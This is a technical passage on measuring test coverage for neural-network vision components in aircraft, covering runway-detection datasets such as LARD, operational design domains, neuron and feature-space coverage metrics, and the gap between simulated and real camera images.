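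A single moment in flight can produce many different inputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describes a traffic detector that divides each 12-megapixel photograph into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. One photograph makes about 50 tiles, all with the same altitude, pitch, roll and time of day, but one tile may show a cloud, another a town, and perhaps one an aircraft.

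### Runway data sets and their stated ODDs

The best-documented public example is LARD, a set of runway images made by a French group that includes Airbus and the aerospace laboratory ONERA. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defines an approach cone with six parameters. The aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Yaw and roll stay within 10 degrees, and pitch is between 0 and 8 degrees nose-down. The runway must also have the usual threshold stripes and be fully visible in clear daylight.

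*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that Google Earth Studio, which produced the images, could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team excluded these conditions from the ODD. This is legitimate if the component is switched off in those conditions, but it makes full coverage easier by removing the conditions in which a camera is most likely to perform poorly.

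In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) extended the data to airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They drew aircraft positions at random and rendered the view from each one in three virtual globes and two flight simulators.

| Data set | Images | Runways | Distance to the runway | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalean (2021) | Over 200,000 real, over 30,000 rendered | At 14 airports | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | Daylight, good visibility |
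| LARD (2023) | 16,654 rendered, 103 real | 32 in training, others in testing | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Clear daylight |
| LARD 2.0 (2026) | About 110,000 rendered | About 980 at 260 airports | 0.15 to 3.2 nautical miles | Clear daylight |

LARD 2.0 is large, but it covers little of its ODD if testers count full combinations of parameter bins. Six position and attitude parameters with ten bins each give a million combinations, and about half remain after the tighter limits on roll and yaw near the runway. The plan was for 30 positions per runway, about 30,000 in all, which could fill at most 6% of the remaining combinations. Rendering a position in five tools gives five images but fills only one combination.

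Airports with several runways create another problem for the grid, because an aircraft can be inside one runway's approach cone but outside its neighbour's, which puts the same image in the ODD for only one of them. Bougacha and colleagues labelled each visible runway separately and added an "extended ODD" for those just beyond the limits. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the extended ODD. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808. But on the ODD itself, its score for matching the true runway outlines fell from 0.97 to 0.87 (out of 1), because its extra detections counted as errors.

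The researchers also propose a score calculated after the test, using whichever set of borderline runways gives the detector the best result. This score is useful for comparing detectors, but an applicant should decide before the test which runways the component must report.

### Performance on unfamiliar runways

Daedalean's own results show that position coverage misses something important. The team measured the second network's error, in pixels, in locating the runway threshold on several groups of images kept out of training. The network also estimated the standard deviation of its error. If those estimates were right, about 68% of the errors would be smaller than the estimated standard deviation.

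| Images | Median error | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Errors within the network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images from the flights used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Other approaches to a familiar runway, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Other approaches to a familiar runway, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways left out of training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about ten times as large as on images from the training flights, and the network was far too confident. These figures come from partway through a training run, so the finished system may have done better. The comparison still matters for coverage because approaches to two different runways can cover the same combinations of positions.

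The first row also shows why test images must be chosen carefully. An image taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image is almost a copy of it, so good results on such images are weak evidence of performance on new flights. Dario and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning each runway to a single data set. Bougacha and colleagues divided their data by airport, which also keeps parallel runways at one airport from being split between data sets.

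### Features that decide the output but are not in the ODD

A runway detector can learn to rely on anything that usually accompanies a runway. Cappi and colleagues asked which features it should use. They consider the runway's four-sided shape, its contrast with the surrounding ground and its main markings essential. A control tower, taxiways or the dark tyre marks left by landing aircraft can support a detection, but the detector must also work without them. Vegetation colour and the presence of mountains should make no difference. They also suggest a list of features, such as cars on a motorway, that should rule out a detection when an object resembles a runway.

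The useful features also change during the approach. In a LARD 2.0 image taken 6 kilometres out, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long is about 7 pixels wide and 16 pixels tall, so the threshold stripes are invisible. At 280 metres, the runway is about 140 pixels wide. A detector that relies on tyre marks might therefore pass tests at a distance, where none are visible, and fail close up on a newly resurfaced runway. A hangar's shadow hiding one edge of the runway, or a wet surface reflecting the sky, can cause similar errors. As with icing, the coverage figure would not reveal such an error if the ODD omitted the feature that caused it.

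Engineers can look for these features by covering part of an image and checking how much the output changes. Cima and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of analysis showed that a classifier was telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But they also cite evidence that several popular methods for highlighting important pixels produce similar results for trained and untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues add that such methods can show that a network uses sensible features, but not that it will work on new images. Engineers can get more convincing evidence by editing the tyre marks out of a set of images and counting how many detections disappear. If many do, they should add tyre marks to the ODD as a parameter.

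Features that the ODD doesn't list also matter when the camera has to find people. A monitor for altitude and light would not detect that a person's clothes were the same colour as the grass, and a coverage grid built from those two parameters would not show it either. DLR researchers worked on a system that detects people on the ground, which could help an unmanned aircraft avoid landing on them. In *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), they checked during flight tests whether the system stayed inside its ODD, and concluded that this can support both performance and safety. Related work by the group combines several smaller monitors, each for different parameters, with a check for unusual images.

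### Coverage inside the network

Since the ODD parameters describe an image so incompletely, researchers have tried measuring coverage by what happens inside the network. Pei and colleagues introduced the first such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the network's units, and it counts as activated when its output is above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons)

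Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, was meant to fix a weakness in code coverage, where one test can execute every line. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure at least distinguishes small test sets from large ones.

Later versions of neuron coverage are finer-grained. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes k-multisection coverage, in which testers record the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divide it into k sections, and count the sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage instead counts outputs outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes six such measures, including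 one modelled on the DAL A criterion for code. The paper applies the tool to TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to help an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway.

These measures consider neurons one at a time, much as the DLR representativeness check considers ODD parameters. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that coverage should show whether inputs have passed through all possible cases of neuron activity. One small VerticalCAS network has 125 hidden units, each either on or off, which would give 2<sup>125</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>, patterns. Most of these patterns probably cannot occur, but nobody knows which ones.

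The evidence that neuron coverage finds faults is also weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images to raise neuron coverage, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a more lopsided mix of predictions. This is a serious objection, because testers who try to maximise neuron coverage can make their tests worse.

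A programmer writes a branch of code to handle a particular case, whereas neurons come out of training with no assigned purpose, so a neuron that never activates may be useless.

### Coverage of the learned feature space

A more promising approach uses the network's last hidden layer, which summarizes the whole image as a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Each list is a point in a learned feature space, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together. Engineers can plot test images and images recorded in flight in this space and look for regions that contain flight images but no test images. A related measure, surprise adequacy, scores a new input by how unlikely it is given the training data. One version uses kernel density estimation, which DLR applied to ODD parameters.

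This search can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list. If wet runways form their own cluster, they show up as a gap even when wet surfaces are not listed in the ODD. The search also needs no labels. Daedalean's annotators took about 20 seconds per image, or 1,100 hours for 200,000 images, so finding the unusual images first and labeling only those saves a lot of time. The handwritten-digit study by Cody and colleagues offers some experimental support, since coverage predicted errors only after they added a position on a learned map to their hand-chosen factors.

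But coverage measured in the feature space can also miss conditions, because the features keep only the distinctions the network learned in training. If the network has learned to ignore the difference between light haze and clear air, it maps hazy and clear images to nearby points, and a test set without haze appears complete. If thicker haze then causes errors, engineers would have known to test for it only from the ODD's visibility parameter. They therefore need to measure coverage of both the feature space and the ODD parameters.

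A gap in the feature space is also much harder to fill than an empty bin combination. The features are a few hundred unnamed numbers, so a gap doesn't correspond to a distance, sun angle or airport that a test flight could cover. Software can generate an image whose features fall in the gap, but it may be an image no camera would ever record. The gap may also be unreachable, and engineers have no equivalent of the altitude limit to prove it. A target of 100% coverage therefore makes no sense. Each retraining also changes the coordinates, so engineers have to redo the analysis.

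Engineers can examine the real images closest to the gap in the feature space. If most of them show low sun on a wet runway, an expert can recognise this, add surface condition to the ODD and plan flights or simulations in those conditions. The feature space helps improve the list of parameters, but the coverage claim still depends on that list.

### Does a simulated image cover a real condition?

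Covering rare combinations of conditions with real flights is slow and sometimes dangerous, so simulation is the practical alternative. Simulation raises few doubts about the VerticalCAS network itself, since a simulated encounter gives it the same numbers as a real one. For a network that takes camera images, however, a rendered image only resembles what the camera would record, and the network may react to differences that a person would not notice.

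Bougacha and colleagues measured how much such differences matter by training detectors on images from one tool and testing them on images from the others. A detector trained only on the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, both of which lay satellite photographs over the terrain, worked reasonably well on each other's images. The detector trained on all five sources performed best on average. All five sources are synthetic, so the experiment shows that the choice of simulator matters but not which one is closest to a real camera.

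The original LARD allows a small comparison with real images. Ducoffe and colleagues used only synthetic images for training but included 103 labelled images from videos of real landings in the test set. Even if a detector found the runway in all 103 and the images were independent, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3% of such images. The videos also lack the aircraft's position, so testers cannot assign the real images to bin combinations. Cappi and colleagues compared other properties, such as where the runway appears in the picture, and found that runways in the real images were shifted slightly towards the bottom right because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. They did not show that the synthetic images represent real ones, a harder task that they left to future work.

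Tests on simulated images can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In Daedalean's tests, the median error in locating the threshold was 0.8 pixels on rendered images and 1.6 on comparable real ones. Part of the difference may come from the labels, which are exact for rendered images and drawn by people for real ones. Either way, an applicant who used rendered images for the rare combinations and averaged those results with the rest would report a smaller error than the camera system achieves on real images.

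The simulator can also put an image in the wrong bin. Bougacha and colleagues found that the position of the same coordinates typically differs by a few metres between tools. At 280 metres from the threshold, a sideways shift of 3 metres changes the viewing angle by 0.6 degrees, which is a tenth of the permitted range and the width of one bin. The team corrected the runway positions separately for each tool before labelling the images.

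EASA prefers real test data but allows simulated images if the applicant justifies them. Balduzzi and colleagues, following the first joint report by EASA and Daedalean, write that nobody should use synthetic data without proper analysis. They put fully rendered images in a separate validation set and used altered copies of real images, such as rotated or brightened ones, only for training. Cappi and colleagues draw a similar requirement from the draft industry standard, which is to compare images from a generator with those from a real camera.

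Engineers can check simulated images against real ones by rendering a simulated version of each real image, with the same camera position, sun and weather, and comparing the network's outputs on the two. Comparing overall success rates is not enough. If the network detects 95 of 100 runways in both sets but misses different ones, the simulator is not reproducing the causes of failure. Engineers can then group the pairs by condition to find where the outputs differ.

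Simulators will probably reproduce geometry best. Any renderer can calculate how an unusual approach angle changes the runway's outline, so rendered images are a reasonable way to fill Daedalean's 300 empty position combinations, provided that the twins agree in the neighbouring combinations. The appearance of fog, glare and wet asphalt depends on how light scatters and how the particular camera responds. Agreement in clear weather is therefore weak evidence of agreement in these conditions, and an applicant would need at least some real images of each. Applicants should also report real and simulated coverage separately. For Daedalean's grid, that would mean reporting 70% from real images and 30% from simulation rather than a combined 100%.
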